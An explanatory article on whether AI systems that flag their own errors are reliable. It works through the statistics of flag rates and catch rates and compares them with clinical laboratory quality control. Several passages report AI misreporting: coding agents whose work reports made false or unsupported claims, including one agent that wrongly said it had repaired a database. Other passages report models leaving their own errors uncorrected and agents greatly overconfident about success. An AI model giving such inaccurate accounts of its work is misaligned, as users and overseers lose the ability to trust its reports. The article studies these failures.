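# When an AI system flags its own errors: sign of reliability or sign of failure

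## What does it mean for an AI system to flag its own errors?

Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, sometimes signal that their own output is wrong or doubtful. For example, a chatbot may reply that it doesn't know, or a coding assistant may finish a job and report that part of it still fails. Any such signal is a flag, and a system's flag rate is the share of its outputs that it flags.

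Suppose two systems each flag about one output in nine. System A makes few mistakes and flags nearly all of them, so a user can safely rely on its unflagged outputs. System B makes many mistakes and flags a minority of them, so its unflagged outputs are often wrong. Nobody can tell A from B by counting flags, as the arithmetic in the next section shows.

### Four kinds of flag

The simplest flag is abstention. For example, a chatbot may say it doesn't know what year a small-town library opened. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, put 6,000 factual questions to language models and told them to answer only if confident. A second model then graded each reply as correct, partly correct, incorrect or not attempted. "Not attempted" covers replies that admit a lack of knowledge or ask for more context. *Know Your Limits* (2024), a survey of research on abstention, also counts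 refusals of dangerous requests. Those refusals are no use as error flags, because a model can know how to make a poison and still refuse to explain it. DeBonis, in *Can AI Say "I Don't Know"?*, a September 2026 profile of the pharmacist and AI researcher Andrea Sikora, concluded that language models do not abstain by default, though interventions seem to help.

A model can also answer and state its doubt, for example by saying that the last train leaves at 23:40 but that it is only about 60% sure. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, favour this over a choice between answering and abstaining, because a wrong answer with an honest hedge is a guess the user can check. They add that a model which hedges everything equally gives no signal about which answers to doubt. Overconfidence is also common. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026),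 in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, asked AI agents (systems that carry out tasks over many steps) to estimate their chances of success. Some that succeeded 22% of the time predicted 77%, so their estimates would have given users little warning of failure.

Some flags appear in the middle of the work. For example, a model splitting a restaurant bill writes that 84 divided by 4 is 24, adds "Wait, that's not right", and continues with 21. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) treats words such as "Wait", "Hold on" and "Hmm" as markers of correction. In one test, Tsui planted the answer 3 to the sum 1 + 1 in the model's own reply, and the model ended its turn without comment. When the same wrong answer appeared in the user's message, the model pointed out that the sum is 2, so it had the knowledge to correct the error in both cases. Most of the 14 open-source models in the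 study showed this gap between correcting a user's errors and correcting their own, so the absence of a correction is poor evidence that the work has no errors.

The remaining kind of flag comes after the work, as when an assistant that has booked a trip reports that the hotel never confirmed. Here it matters who found the error. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, describe an agent that repaired a database and said the missing tables would now exist. The user restarted the server and met the same errors. Only when challenged did the agent re-examine its code and find that the code discarded every instruction for creating the tables. Its admission counts as a flag, but the user caught the error, so anyone measuring how well a system finds its own errors should count the reports it volunteers separately from those it makes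 only when challenged. Yang and colleagues also checked 435 work reports against the agents' own records and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 162 of them, or 37%. Some of the unsupported claims may have been true, and some of those jobs may have gone fine, but a final report that mentions no errors is still weak evidence that there were none.

### Right or wrong, flagged or not

Every output is either right or wrong, and the system either flags it or doesn't, whatever form the flag takes. The table shows 100 answers from a hypothetical system.

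| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 15 (caught errors) | 5 (missed errors) | 20 |
| Right | 4 (false alarms) | 76 (sound answers) | 80 |
| Total | 19 | 81 | 100 |

The underlying error rate is the share of all outputs that are wrong before anyone acts on a flag, which here is 20%. The catch rate, also called sensitivity or recall, is the share of wrong outputs that the system flags, here 15 of 20, or 75%. The false alarm rate is the share of right outputs that it flags, here 4 of 80, or 5%. This equals one minus what statisticians call specificity. The residual error rate is the share of unflagged outputs that are wrong, here 5 of 81, or about 6%. This is the error rate users face when an answer arrives without a warning.

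Someone watching the system sees only the bottom row, which shows 19 flags and 81 answers without one. Filling in the rows above requires knowing the right answers. Abstentions are even harder to classify, because a model that declines leaves no answer to grade. Whether it avoided an error or withheld a good answer depends on what it would have written.

Experimenters can partly avoid this difficulty by planting errors. In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, Kraishan (2026) made agents' software tools fail at a chosen moment and recorded whether the agents treated the result as a problem. They did so in 91.3% of trials when the tool returned an explicit error message, 58.8% when it returned a plausible wrong value, and 26.8% when no fault was planted. The catch rate therefore depends on both the system and the kind of error, and a single figure can hide a large weakness. However, the planted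 faults came from the tools, and an agent may do better or worse at catching its own mistakes. The 26.8% is also not purely a false alarm rate, because the test environments sometimes produced genuine errors that nobody had planted.

### Calibration and discrimination

When a flag takes the form of a confidence figure, the figure can be good in two separate ways. Calibration is agreement between stated confidence and how often the system is right. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) puts it as a question: when a model states 40% confidence, is it correct 40% of the time? Discrimination is how well the figures rank right answers above wrong ones, whatever the figures happen to be. A system can have either without the other, as two imaginary systems show, each of them right 60% of the time:

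- It states 60% confidence on every answer: perfect calibration, no discrimination.
- It states 99% on every right answer and 85% on every wrong one: perfect discrimination, poor calibration.

In an example from Yona and colleagues, a system states 60% confidence in every answer and is right 60% of the time. Its confidence matches its average accuracy but doesn't show which answers are wrong. A system that states 99% when it is right and 85% when it is wrong is badly overconfident, yet a user who learned to distrust every answer below 90% would catch all its errors with no false alarms.

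Researchers put numbers on both properties. For calibration they often use the expected calibration error. They sort answers into bins by stated confidence, take the gap in each bin between average confidence and the share of right answers, and average the gaps, giving fuller bins more weight:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |acc(b) − conf(b)|

Here n_b is the number of answers in bin b, N is the total number of answers, acc(b) is the share of answers in the bin that are right, and conf(b) is their average confidence. The constant-60% system scores 0, which is perfect. The overconfident one scores 0.6 × 0.01 + 0.4 × 0.85, or about 0.35. The usual measure of discrimination is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026) explains it as the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence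 than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing and the constant-60% system both score 0.5, while the overconfident system scores a perfect 1.

Researchers disagree about whether calibration or discrimination matters more. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) points out that a model can inflate all its confidences by the same amount without changing its AUROC, and therefore treats AUROC as less useful for deployment. Yona and colleagues recommend that anyone trying to reduce factual errors prioritize discrimination. They have the better case for flags, because a flag has to pick out particular answers and only discrimination can do that, whereas a user who must decide from one stated percentage whether to place a bet needs calibration. The published AUROC values they collected for factual questions mostly lie between 0.70 and 0.85. In their simulation with an AUROC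 of 0.71, a model that cut its error rate from 25% to 5% by abstaining had to discard 52% of its valid answers, which is its false alarm rate in the table's terms.

The distinction also helps reconcile two seemingly conflicting findings. *EmbodiedMonitor* (2026), a study of agents that act in a physical or simulated environment, found that all eight models judged their work more accurately after finishing than before starting, though they still generally overestimated it. Kaddour and colleagues found that forecasts made beforehand tended to discriminate better than a standard review afterwards, though the differences were not always significant. Both findings can hold because an agent's estimates can become more accurate overall without getting better at separating successes from failures.

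### Two readings of the same flags

On the reassuring reading, frequent flagging shows that a system can recognize its limits. Anthropic offered evidence for this when it released Claude Opus 4.8 in May 2026. It reported that early testers found the model more likely to flag uncertainties about its work, and that in the company's own tests the model was around four times less likely than its predecessor to leave flaws in its code unmentioned. The second finding is much stronger evidence because it measures the share of flaws that the model failed to flag. If the older model failed to flag 40 of every 100 flaws, the newer one would fail to flag about 10. Users would be right to prefer the newer model, provided that it doesn't also write far more flawed code.

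On the worrying reading, flagged errors are only some of the errors a system makes. If it consistently catches half its errors, twice as many flags mean twice as many errors, half of them unflagged. Even a real gain from flagging can be overestimated. Willison (2026), in *Claude Opus 4.8*, quotes Anthropic's own documentation for the finding that the model had the lowest rate of incorrect answers of six models on every benchmark, mainly because it abstained when uncertain rather than because it answered more questions correctly. Users benefit from seeing fewer false answers, but this doesn't mean the model gives more correct ones. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that under their own scoring, which gives a point for a right answer, subtracts one for a wrong answer and counts an abstention as zero, a model that abstained from every question would have come fourth of the 36 they tested.

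In October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 mathematical manuscripts by an internal AI model and withdrew three of them within a day over a sign error, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). This could be a sign of reliability, since the company found the error quickly and traced it to the two papers that depended on it, but three withdrawals on the first day could also mean that more will follow in the coming months. The company flagged the error, not the model, and a single mistake led to all three withdrawals, so even a careful count of flags may not match the number of errors.

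Users need to know which reading holds because it determines which outputs they should check. They can check only the flagged outputs from System A, but System B's unflagged outputs are the dangerous ones. Mistaken trust wastes time even when it does no other harm. In the cases that Yang and colleagues traced, sorting out a false or unsupported claim took an average of 4.3 further messages from the user and almost 13 minutes of the agent's working time. The consequences could be much worse in a hospital.

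Developers need to know whether a model makes many errors or fails to catch them, because the first problem calls for more knowledge or skill and the second for better detection. A change in the flag rate alone doesn't show which of the two has changed. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 gives a small example. On the public AA-Omniscience questions, the model abstained less often than its predecessor, Mythos 5. It gave more right answers and more wrong ones, and its net score stayed within the margin of error, so a large part of the change was in how readily it answered.

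Regulators have difficulty interpreting flags because they mostly read about them in documents that the developer wrote. Anthropic names California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice among the rules it has to meet, and says that it ran most of its evaluations in-house, with outside evaluators testing some versions of the model. A regulator who takes a rising flag rate as a sign of safety could reward System B.

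Clinical laboratories, which analyse blood and other samples for doctors, check their work in two ways. In internal quality control, staff measure samples with known values, usually at the start of a shift or after servicing an instrument, to detect faults before patients' results go out. In proficiency testing, an outside organiser sends similar samples to many laboratories, keeps the true values secret until the round is over, and compares the reported results to see whether each laboratory measures correctly at all. An AI system's flags resemble the internal checks but are weaker, because a system in use usually has no known answer to compare its output with.

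## What does the number of flags say about the number of errors?

A system can flag an output that is wrong or one that is right, so its flag rate has two parts. Let p be the underlying error rate, s the catch rate and a the false alarm rate. Wrong outputs make up a share p of the total and the system flags a share s of them, which contributes p × s. Right outputs make up the other 1 − p and the system flags a share a of them, which contributes (1 − p) × a. Together:

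flag rate = p·s + (1 − p)·a

For the 100 answers in the earlier table, the equation gives 0.20 × 0.75 + 0.80 × 0.05 = 0.19, which matches the 19 flags. Epidemiologists use the same equation for medical tests. *A tutorial in estimating the prevalence of disease in humans and animals* uses it to relate the share of subjects who test positive to the share who have the disease.

Counting flags gives the left side of this equation but none of the three quantities on the right. The count does limit two of them, because the flag rate is a weighted average of s and a and so always lies between them. If a system flags 11.6% of its outputs, and flags wrong ones more readily than right ones, it must catch at least 11.6% of its errors and raise false alarms on at most 11.6% of its right answers. But the error rate, p, could be anything from 0 to 100%. If every flag is a false alarm, the system may make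 no errors at all. If it catches every error and raises no false alarms, its error rate is 11.6%. If it raises no false alarms but catches only 11.6% of its errors, every output is wrong.

Even without false alarms, the number of flags doesn't determine the number of errors. *Estimating the rate of defects under imperfect sampling inspection* (Gadrich and Katriel, 2017) considers a factory inspector who misses some defects but never reports one that isn't there. Ten defects per item with a 40% chance of spotting each one produce the same pattern of counts as five defects per item with an 80% chance. The inspector can't distinguish the two cases by checking more items, however many, but adding a second, independent inspector makes it possible.

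### Two systems with the same flag rate

Systems A and B from the previous section can now have numbers. The counts below are for 1,000 outputs from each.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Underlying error rate | 2% | 20% |
| Catch rate | 90% | 50% |
| False alarm rate | 10% | 2% |
| Errors caught | 18 | 100 |
| False alarms | 98 | 16 |
| **Total flags** | **116** | **116** |
| Errors missed | 2 | 100 |
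| Unflagged outputs | 884 | 884 |
| Share of flags that are real errors | 16% | 86% |
| Residual error rate | 0.23% | 11.3% |

Both systems flag 11.6% of their outputs. A user who relies on the unflagged outputs will encounter an error in about one in 440 from System A and about one in nine from System B.

System B nevertheless seems more reliable to anyone who follows up its flags, because 86% of them turn out to be real errors. Five out of six of System A's flags are false alarms, so its users may well get tired of them. But even if they ignored every flag, only 2% of the outputs they used would be wrong, compared with 11.3% of System B's unflagged outputs.

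The accuracy of flags is a poor guide to a system's reliability because it depends heavily on how many errors there are to find. Suppose System B's developer cuts its error rate from 20% to 2% without changing its catch rate or false alarm rate. The residual error rate falls from 11.3% to about 1%, but the share of flags that are real errors also falls, from 86% to 34%, because the system has fewer errors to catch and more right answers to flag by mistake.

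### A fixed budget of flags

In practice, someone often sets the flag rate in advance, because a person has to check the flagged outputs and has time for only so many. Gulati and Wunder (2026), in *Auditing the Judge*, studied this situation and proved an identity for the errors that remain. In the notation used here:

residual error rate = p(1 − s) / (1 − flag rate)

The numerator is the share of all outputs that are wrong and unflagged, and the denominator is the share that are unflagged. For System B this gives 0.20 × 0.50 / 0.884, or 11.3%. When p and the flag rate are fixed, the catch rate determines the residual error rate, so a developer who reports improvements in both is counting the same improvement twice.

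Gulati and Wunder tested two ways of choosing which answers to flag. Three open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters solved problems from two mathematics collections, GSM8K and MATH, and were then asked whether each of their answers was correct. One method scored each answer by the probability the model put on "yes" rather than "no". The other used a probe, a small classifier trained to predict correctness from the model's internal activations while it was judging the answer. Each method flagged the 5% of answers that it scored lowest. The last column of the table applies the identity to the probe's results.

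| Model and problems | Underlying error rate | Caught by own verdict | Caught by probe | Residual error rate with probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B, GSM8K | 6.1% | 26.3% | 48.7% | 3.3% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, GSM8K | 8.1% | 30.8% | 40.2% | 5.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, GSM8K | 17.8% | 12.0% | 22.7% | 14.5% |
| Gemma 3 12B, MATH | 18.4% | 20.0% | 25.4% | 14.4% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, MATH | 27.0% | 15.7% | 17.0% | 23.5% |
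| Llama 3.1 8B, MATH | 49.4% | 8.0% | 10.1% | 46.8% |

The probe caught more errors in all six cases, so the models' internal states contained information about errors that was missing from their verdicts. But the flag rate was 5% in every row, while the residual error rate ranged from 3.3% to 46.8%. Llama's results on MATH are an extreme version of System B. Almost every answer the probe flagged there was wrong, but so were nearly half of the unflagged answers. A perfect detector could hardly have done better, because it could flag only five of every 100 answers and 49 were wrong. For Gemma on GSM8K, only about 59% of the flagged answers were wrong, but about 97% of the unflagged answers were right.

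The experiment also shows a limit of AUROC, the measure of discrimination from the previous section. On GSM8K, the two methods had similar AUROCs for Qwen (0.873 for the verdict and 0.858 for the probe, a difference that could be chance), but at the 5% budget the probe caught 9.3 percentage points more of the errors. Gulati and Wunder explain the mismatch by proving that AUROC depends on the average catch rate over all possible budgets. Performance at an 80% budget therefore counts as much as performance at 5%, even though it matters little to a team that can check only 5% of the answers. On MATH, the probe stayed ahead at every budget tested. On GSM8K, its lead grew at larger budgets for Llama, but at 20% it was no longer clearly ahead for Gemma or Qwen.

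Achieving these gains required training the probe on thousands of answers that the researchers had already marked as right or wrong. The gains also didn't carry over well. When Gulati and Wunder trained the probe on one collection of problems and used it on the other, its AUROC fell in all six tests, by between 0.04 and 0.27, and the model's own verdict did better in five of them. The model's numerical precision and the permitted answer length changed along with the problems, so the change of problems may not fully explain the drop. Still, a catch rate measured in one setting is weak evidence about the catch rate in another.

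### Working back from flags to errors

If someone has measured s and a, the flag-rate equation has only one unknown left. Moving a to the other side and dividing gives:

p = (flag rate − a) / (s − a)

For System A this is (0.116 − 0.10) / (0.90 − 0.10) = 0.02, and for System B it is (0.116 − 0.02) / (0.50 − 0.02) = 0.20. The formula recovers each system's error rate even though both have the same flag rate. Epidemiologists call it the Rogan–Gladen estimator. Rogan and Gladen published it in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect screening test.

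Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026), in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, apply the estimator to a survey in East Africa in which 12 of 225 pregnant participants, or 5.3%, tested positive for HIV. An earlier validation study had found that the rapid test caught 94.1% of infections and gave a false alarm for 3.1% of people without HIV. Correcting for those rates lowers the estimated share with HIV to 2.4%. However, the standard error is 3.7 percentage points, so the data are compatible with anything from zero to nearly 10%. Most of that uncertainty comes from the false alarm rate, which was estimated from one false positive among 32 people without HIV. With no false positives in that group, the estimate would have been 5.7%. With two, it would have been about −1%. Edwards and colleagues point out that an impossible result like this shows that the assumed rates don't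 fit the observed count.

The same thing can happen with an AI system that makes few errors. Suppose a tester puts System A's false alarm rate at 8% instead of 10%. The estimated error rate more than doubles, from 2% to 4.4%. At 12%, it becomes −0.5%. The same two-point mistakes move System B's estimate only to 23.2% or 16.5%. System A's estimate is more sensitive because false alarms make up most of its flags, so a small mistake in the false alarm rate can outweigh the few real errors. This makes the method least dependable for systems with low error rates, which are the rates a developer would most like to confirm.

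The estimate also becomes unstable when s and a are close together, because the formula then divides by a number near zero. If a system flags 30% of its wrong answers and 30% of its right ones, it flags 30% of everything whatever its error rate, and the flags carry no information at all. Statisticians call the gap s − a Youden's J. With s and a known exactly and n outputs observed, the variance of the estimate is:

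variance = flag rate × (1 − flag rate) / (n × J²)

Halving J therefore doubles the margin of error, and a tester would need four times as many outputs to make up for it. If s and a are also estimates, the margin is even wider.

Researchers have begun to use this correction for AI judges, which are language models that grade other models' answers. A judge that marks an answer as wrong is in effect flagging it. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give the example of a judge that rejects 70% of wrong answers and 10% of right ones. Its raw rejection rate overstates the error rate when fewer than 25% of the answers are wrong, and understates it when more than 25% are. In one of their examples, narrowing the corrected figure to a range less than 10 percentage points wide takes about 200 human-graded answers, however many the AI judge grades.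 The correction still works if the underlying error rate changes after the human grading, provided that the judge's rejection rates for right and wrong answers stay the same.

That condition can fail badly. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, had AI judges grade two models' answers to biology questions from the MMLU-Pro exam benchmark. For one judge, J was 0.38 on the answers of Qwen 2.5 7B but only 0.09 on those of Gemma 3 12B. Gemma was actually 4.8 percentage points more accurate. When Fiedler applied one shared pair of rates to both models, the corrected estimate put Gemma 33 points behind, with a 95% interval entirely below zero. With separate rates for each model, the interval ran from 64 points behind to 53 points ahead, too wide to show which model was more accurate. A model flagging its own work is a different kind of checker, but the arithmetic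 is the same, so a tester who uses one model's catch rate to interpret another's flags runs the same risk.

### When stated doubts add up to the error rate

In one special case, a system's flags do reveal its error rate without anyone knowing the right answers. If the system attaches a calibrated confidence to every answer, an answer at 95% has a 5% chance of being wrong, and the expected number of errors is simply the sum of the stated doubts. Suppose a model gives 600 answers at 95% confidence, 300 at 70% and 100 at 40%. The expected errors are 600 × 0.05 + 300 × 0.30 + 100 × 0.60 = 30 + 90 + 60 = 180, or 18% of the total. The model can then withhold its least certain answers:

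| Answers withheld | Flag rate | Expected errors among the rest | Residual error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 180 of 1,000 | 18% |
| The 100 at 40% | 10% | 120 of 900 | 13.3% |
| The 400 at 70% or less | 40% | 30 of 600 | 5% |

The model's knowledge is the same in every row. Only the threshold for answering differs, and it moves the flag rate from 0% to 40%. To work out the number of errors, an observer therefore needs to know how many answers the model gives at each level of confidence, not just the flag rate.

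C. K. Chow proved a general version of this result in 1970 for pattern-recognition systems that may reject an input instead of classifying it. *Cost of postselection in decision theory* (Combes and Ferrie, 2015) restates his rule for when to reject. Suppose a wrong answer carries a penalty of 1, a right answer carries none, and a rejection carries a penalty of λ, between 0 and 1. The expected penalty for answering equals the system's doubt, so the system should answer when its doubt is at most λ and reject otherwise. With λ = 0.2, it answers only when it is at least 80% confident. If rejections carry no penalty, no policy does better than rejecting every input, so a high flag rate may mean only that the designers set a low penalty for rejection.

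Chow's result about errors follows from imagining that the system gradually tolerates more doubt. Each small increase in tolerance releases some answers that it used to reject, and if the probabilities are correct, those answers are wrong at a rate equal to the doubt at that point. Adding up these contributions gives the total:

E(t) = −∫₀ᵗ u dR(u)

Here R(u) is the share of inputs the system rejects when it tolerates doubt up to u, and E(t) is the share of all inputs it answers wrongly at tolerance t. The formula has a minus sign because R falls as tolerance rises. In the example, at a tolerance of 0.5, the system releases the 60% of answers that have a doubt of 0.05 and the 30% that have a doubt of 0.30, so E is 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.3 × 0.30 = 0.12. This matches the 120 errors in the table's middle row.

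The weak point is the assumption that the probabilities are correct. *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010) notes that Chow assumed complete knowledge of them, which people rarely have in real problems. Fukunaga and Kessell (1972) used the reject rate on unlabelled samples to test whether a statistical model was valid. But when they had to estimate the model's parameters from data, the error rates they inferred from its rejections were too low. When the probabilities are wrong, the rejection rule also no longer gives the best trade-off between errors and rejections, according to *Multiple Reject Thresholds*.

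Language models have the same problem, and its size varies with the kind of question. In *Know When You're Wrong*, Xie, Liu and Yao (2026) measured the expected calibration error of one model, GLM4 9B, on seven tasks. It was 0.016 for choosing the most sensible ending to a passage and 0.315 for answering trivia questions from memory. Part of this gap may come from the method, since they took confidence from the probabilities of the options in the first task and from a yes-or-no self-assessment in the second. But when the model could consult documents for the trivia questions, the calibration error fell to 0.164, even though they still used self-assessment. The model got about 39% of the trivia questions wrong when it answered from memory. If all of its calibration error on those answers came from overconfidence, its confidence scores would have implied an error rate of only about 8%.

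Further training can improve calibration. Xie and colleagues attribute much of the overconfidence to reinforcement learning, which trains a model to earn rewards and pushes its probabilities towards the extremes. Fine-tuning another model, Qwen3 4B, on examples of correct answers cut its average calibration error from 0.163 to 0.034. However, they tested it on the same seven kinds of task they had trained it on, and they warn that confidence may be unreliable on questions unlike those in training.

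The sum of doubts can't be relied on when the kind of question changes, because a model that is calibrated on one pool of questions may be overconfident on another. Suppose the model in the example moves from general knowledge to local tax rules, where its answers at 95% confidence are right only 70% of the time. It still gives 600 answers at 95%, 300 at 70% and 100 at 40%, so the doubts still add up to 180, but it now makes 180 + 90 + 60 = 330 errors. If it withholds the 400 least certain answers, the flag rate is still 40%, but 30% of the remaining answers are wrong instead of 5%.

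Calibration can fail even when the checking hasn't changed. If System A's underlying error rate rose from 2% to 20% while its catch rate and false alarm rate stayed the same, the share of its flags that were real errors would rise from 16% to 69%, and its residual error rate would rise from 0.23% to 2.7%. Anyone who still took a flag to mean a 16% chance of error would greatly underestimate the risk. Lee and colleagues use Bayes' rule to make the same point about AI judges. The Rogan–Gladen formula would still work after this change, because it relies only on s and a. It would fail in the tax example if the model's overconfidence there lowered its catch rate.

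### Three reasons for a rising flag rate

Suppose System B's flag rate rises from 11.6% to 16.4% after an update. Any one of the following changes would produce exactly that rise:

| What changed | Flag rate | Share of flags that are real errors | Residual error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (before the update) | 11.6% | 86% | 11.3% |
| More errors: p rises from 20% to 30% | 16.4% | 91% | 17.9% |
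| Better catching: s rises from 50% to 74% | 16.4% | 90% | 6.2% |
| More false alarms: a rises from 2% to 8% | 16.4% | 61% | 12.0% |

Making more errors makes the system much more dangerous, while catching a larger share of them nearly halves the residual error rate. When the system raises more false alarms, it misses the same number of errors, but the residual error rate rises slightly because fewer correct answers are left unflagged.

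A steady flag rate is no more informative. If System B's error rate halved to 10% and its catch rate rose to 98%, it would still flag 11.6% of its outputs, even though its residual error rate would fall from 11.3% to 0.23%.

Checking whether each flag is right would help expose false alarms, since only 61% of the flags would be real errors in that case. It would barely distinguish a system that makes more errors from one that catches a larger share of them, because 91% of flags would be right in the first case and 90% in the second. Telling those two apart requires measuring the catch rate directly, for instance with planted errors, or checking a sample of the unflagged outputs. About one in six of those outputs would be wrong if the system makes more errors, and about one in sixteen if it catches a larger share.

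## How does a clinical laboratory check itself?

For internal quality control, a laboratory tests samples whose values staff already know, called controls. If an instrument gets a control wrong, every patient result from around the same time is in doubt. A flag therefore applies to a whole batch of results, called a run, rather than to a single result.

### From control sample to decision

Before using a new lot of control material, staff measure it repeatedly to learn what results are normal. *Recommendations for the application and follow-up of quality controls in medical laboratories* (Giannoli, Albarede and colleagues, 2021) advises 10 measurements over 10 days to set the mean and 20 measurements to set the standard deviation (SD), which describes how widely the results scatter. The laboratory should update both figures after a few weeks, when the data also reflect ordinary disturbances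 such as maintenance and recalibration.

Suppose a glucose control has a mean of 5.0 mmol/L and an SD of 0.1. If the results follow a normal distribution, about 95% fall within 2 SD of the mean (4.8 to 5.2) and 99.7% within 3 SD (4.7 to 5.3). Staff plot each new result on a Levey–Jennings chart, which has the date along the bottom and horizontal lines at the mean and at 1, 2 and 3 SD on either side. A result of 5.25 lies 2.5 SD above the mean. A laboratory with a 2 SD limit would hold back its patient results, while one with a 3 SD limit would release them.

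Most laboratories use at least two controls, because an instrument can be accurate at one concentration and wrong at another. The Iranian laboratory in *A 25-year Experience in Quality Assurance* ran one control with normal values and one with abnormal values every working day before it analysed any study samples. The chart can also help staff identify the kind of fault. Poor calibration may shift all the results in one direction, while an unsteady pipette may scatter them more widely in both directions.

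### Missed errors and false alarms

Laboratories judge a control rule by its probability of error detection, which is how often it flags faulty runs, and its probability of false rejection, which is how often it flags sound ones. Giannoli and colleagues set targets of above 90% for detection and below 5% for false rejection.

If a laboratory runs two controls with normally distributed results, each has a 95.45% chance of falling within 2 SD of the mean when the instrument is working properly. The chance that at least one falls outside is therefore 1 − 0.9545², or 8.9%. If a fault shifts every result upwards by 2 SD, the new mean lies exactly on the upper limit and each control has a 50% chance of exceeding it. The laboratory then detects the fault in 1 − 0.5², or 75%, of runs. Moving the limit to 3 SD cuts false rejections to 0.5% but also cuts detection of the same fault to 29%.

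The 2 SD limit meets neither target, and its false alarms are a bigger problem than the 8.9% rate suggests. If one run in 100 has a 2 SD shift, the flag-rate equation from the previous section implies that staff who investigate a flag will find a real error only about 8% of the time.

### Westgard's combined rules

James Westgard and colleagues proposed a way around this trade-off in 1981. They combined several rules that each rarely give a false alarm, and rejected the run if it broke any of them. Westgard, in *"Westgard Rules" and Multirules*, defines the usual five:

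| Rule | Reject the run when |
|---|---|
| 1-3s | one control is more than 3 SD from the mean |
| 2-2s | two controls in a row are beyond the same 2 SD limit |
| R-4s | in one run, one control is more than 2 SD above the mean and another more than 2 SD below |
| 4-1s | four controls in a row are beyond the same 1 SD limit |
| 10x | ten controls in a row are on the same side of the mean |

One result slightly beyond 2 SD is probably due to chance, but two together probably aren't. The next table compares the two single limits with a combination of the first three rules, for one run with two controls.

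| Size of shift | 2 SD limit | 3 SD limit | 1-3s, 2-2s and R-4s |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (false rejection) | 8.9% | 0.5% | 0.7% |
| 1 SD | 29% | 4.5% | 6.4% |
| 2 SD | 75% | 29% | 41% |
| 3 SD | 97% | 75% | 87% |
| 4 SD | 99.9% | 97% | 99% |

The combination detects noticeably more faults than the 3 SD limit, with almost no extra false alarms. It detects fewer than the 2 SD limit in a single run, but the gap narrows if the fault persists. With 4-1s added, the chance of catching a 2 SD shift by the end of the second run is 77%, and the chance of a false alarm over those two runs is 1.6%. With the 2 SD limit, those chances are 94% and 17%.

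The five rules are not equally useful. Walker, Pearson and Schmidt (2020), in *An Analysis of Multirules for Monitoring Assay Quality Control*, simulated a laboratory with a single control and found that 10x did very little to help detect shifts and R-4s did nothing. R-4s is meant to detect increased scatter, but it adds little there too. If an instrument's scatter doubled, adding R-4s to the first two rules would raise detection in a two-control run only from 26.6% to 28.3%.

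Walker and colleagues also question the usual definition of a false rejection, which counts only alarms that go off when there is no shift. Many small shifts are harmless, so investigating them wastes time too. In their simulation, a shift of 1 SD set off an alarm 7.7% of the time when all five rules were used. If a shift of that size doesn't matter to patients, those alarms are also false rejections, and their rate is above the 5% target.

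### Matching the rules to the test

Whether a shift matters depends on how much error doctors can tolerate in that particular test. The sigma metric measures how much room a method has before its errors become too large:

sigma = (total allowable error − bias) / CV

The total allowable error is the largest acceptable difference from the true value, bias is the method's average error (ignoring its direction), and CV, the coefficient of variation, is the SD as a percentage of the mean. Mao, Shao and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating analytical quality in clinical biochemistry laboratory using Six Sigma*, calculated sigma for 20 tests at a hospital in Shandong, China. For amylase, an enzyme that doctors measure to diagnose pancreatitis, the allowable error was 30%, the bias 3.29% and the CV 1.34%, which gives a sigma of 19.9. For sodium, the allowable error was only 5%, and sigma was as low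 as 2.2. They then chose rules for each test accordingly:

| Sigma | Example | Controls | Rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 6 | Amylase | Two | 1-3s |
| 4 to 6 | Total cholesterol | Two | One control beyond 2.5 SD |
| 3 to 4 | Albumin | Two, each measured twice | 1-3s, 2-2s, R-4s and 4-1s |
| Below 3 | Sodium | Three, each measured twice | The same four, plus work to improve the method |

A method with a high sigma can use a lenient rule because only a large shift would do harm, and large shifts are easy to detect. If a shift counts as serious once it pushes 5% of results beyond the allowable error, the smallest serious shift is sigma minus 1.65 SD, because 5% of a normal distribution lies more than 1.65 SD above its mean. A 3 SD limit with two controls catches that shift 99% of the time at a sigma of 6, where it is about 4.35 SD, but only about 10% of the time at a sigma of 3, where it is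 1.35 SD. The bands are rough, though, since at a sigma of exactly 4 the 2.5 SD limit would catch a serious shift in only about 69% of runs.

Sigma also depends heavily on the allowable error the laboratory chooses, as Giannoli and colleagues warn. If the Shandong laboratory had allowed 10% error for sodium instead of 5%, sigma would have risen from 2.2 to 5.7. Sodium would then have qualified for a single lenient rule, even though the laboratory measured it no better than before.

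### Limits too wide to raise an alarm

The easiest way to get fewer flags is to widen the limits. Lim, Badrick and Loh (2020), in *Patient-based quality control for glucometers*, studied a portable glucose meter at a Singapore hospital. The manufacturer had programmed it to accept low-control results from 1.7 to 3.3 mmol/L. Over a month, that control averaged 2.4 with an SD of about 0.075, so limits at 3 SD would have run from roughly 2.2 to 2.6. Across the low and high controls, the manufacturer's limits were 6 to 13 SD from the mean.

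Lim and colleagues calculated how often the low control would reveal a meter that read too high:

| Meter reads too high by | Manufacturer's limit | Limit at 3 SD |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 mmol/L | 0% | 84% |
| 0.5 mmol/L | 0% | 100% |
| 0.8 mmol/L | 1% | 100% |
| 1.0 mmol/L | 63% | 100% |
| 1.5 mmol/L | 100% | 100% |

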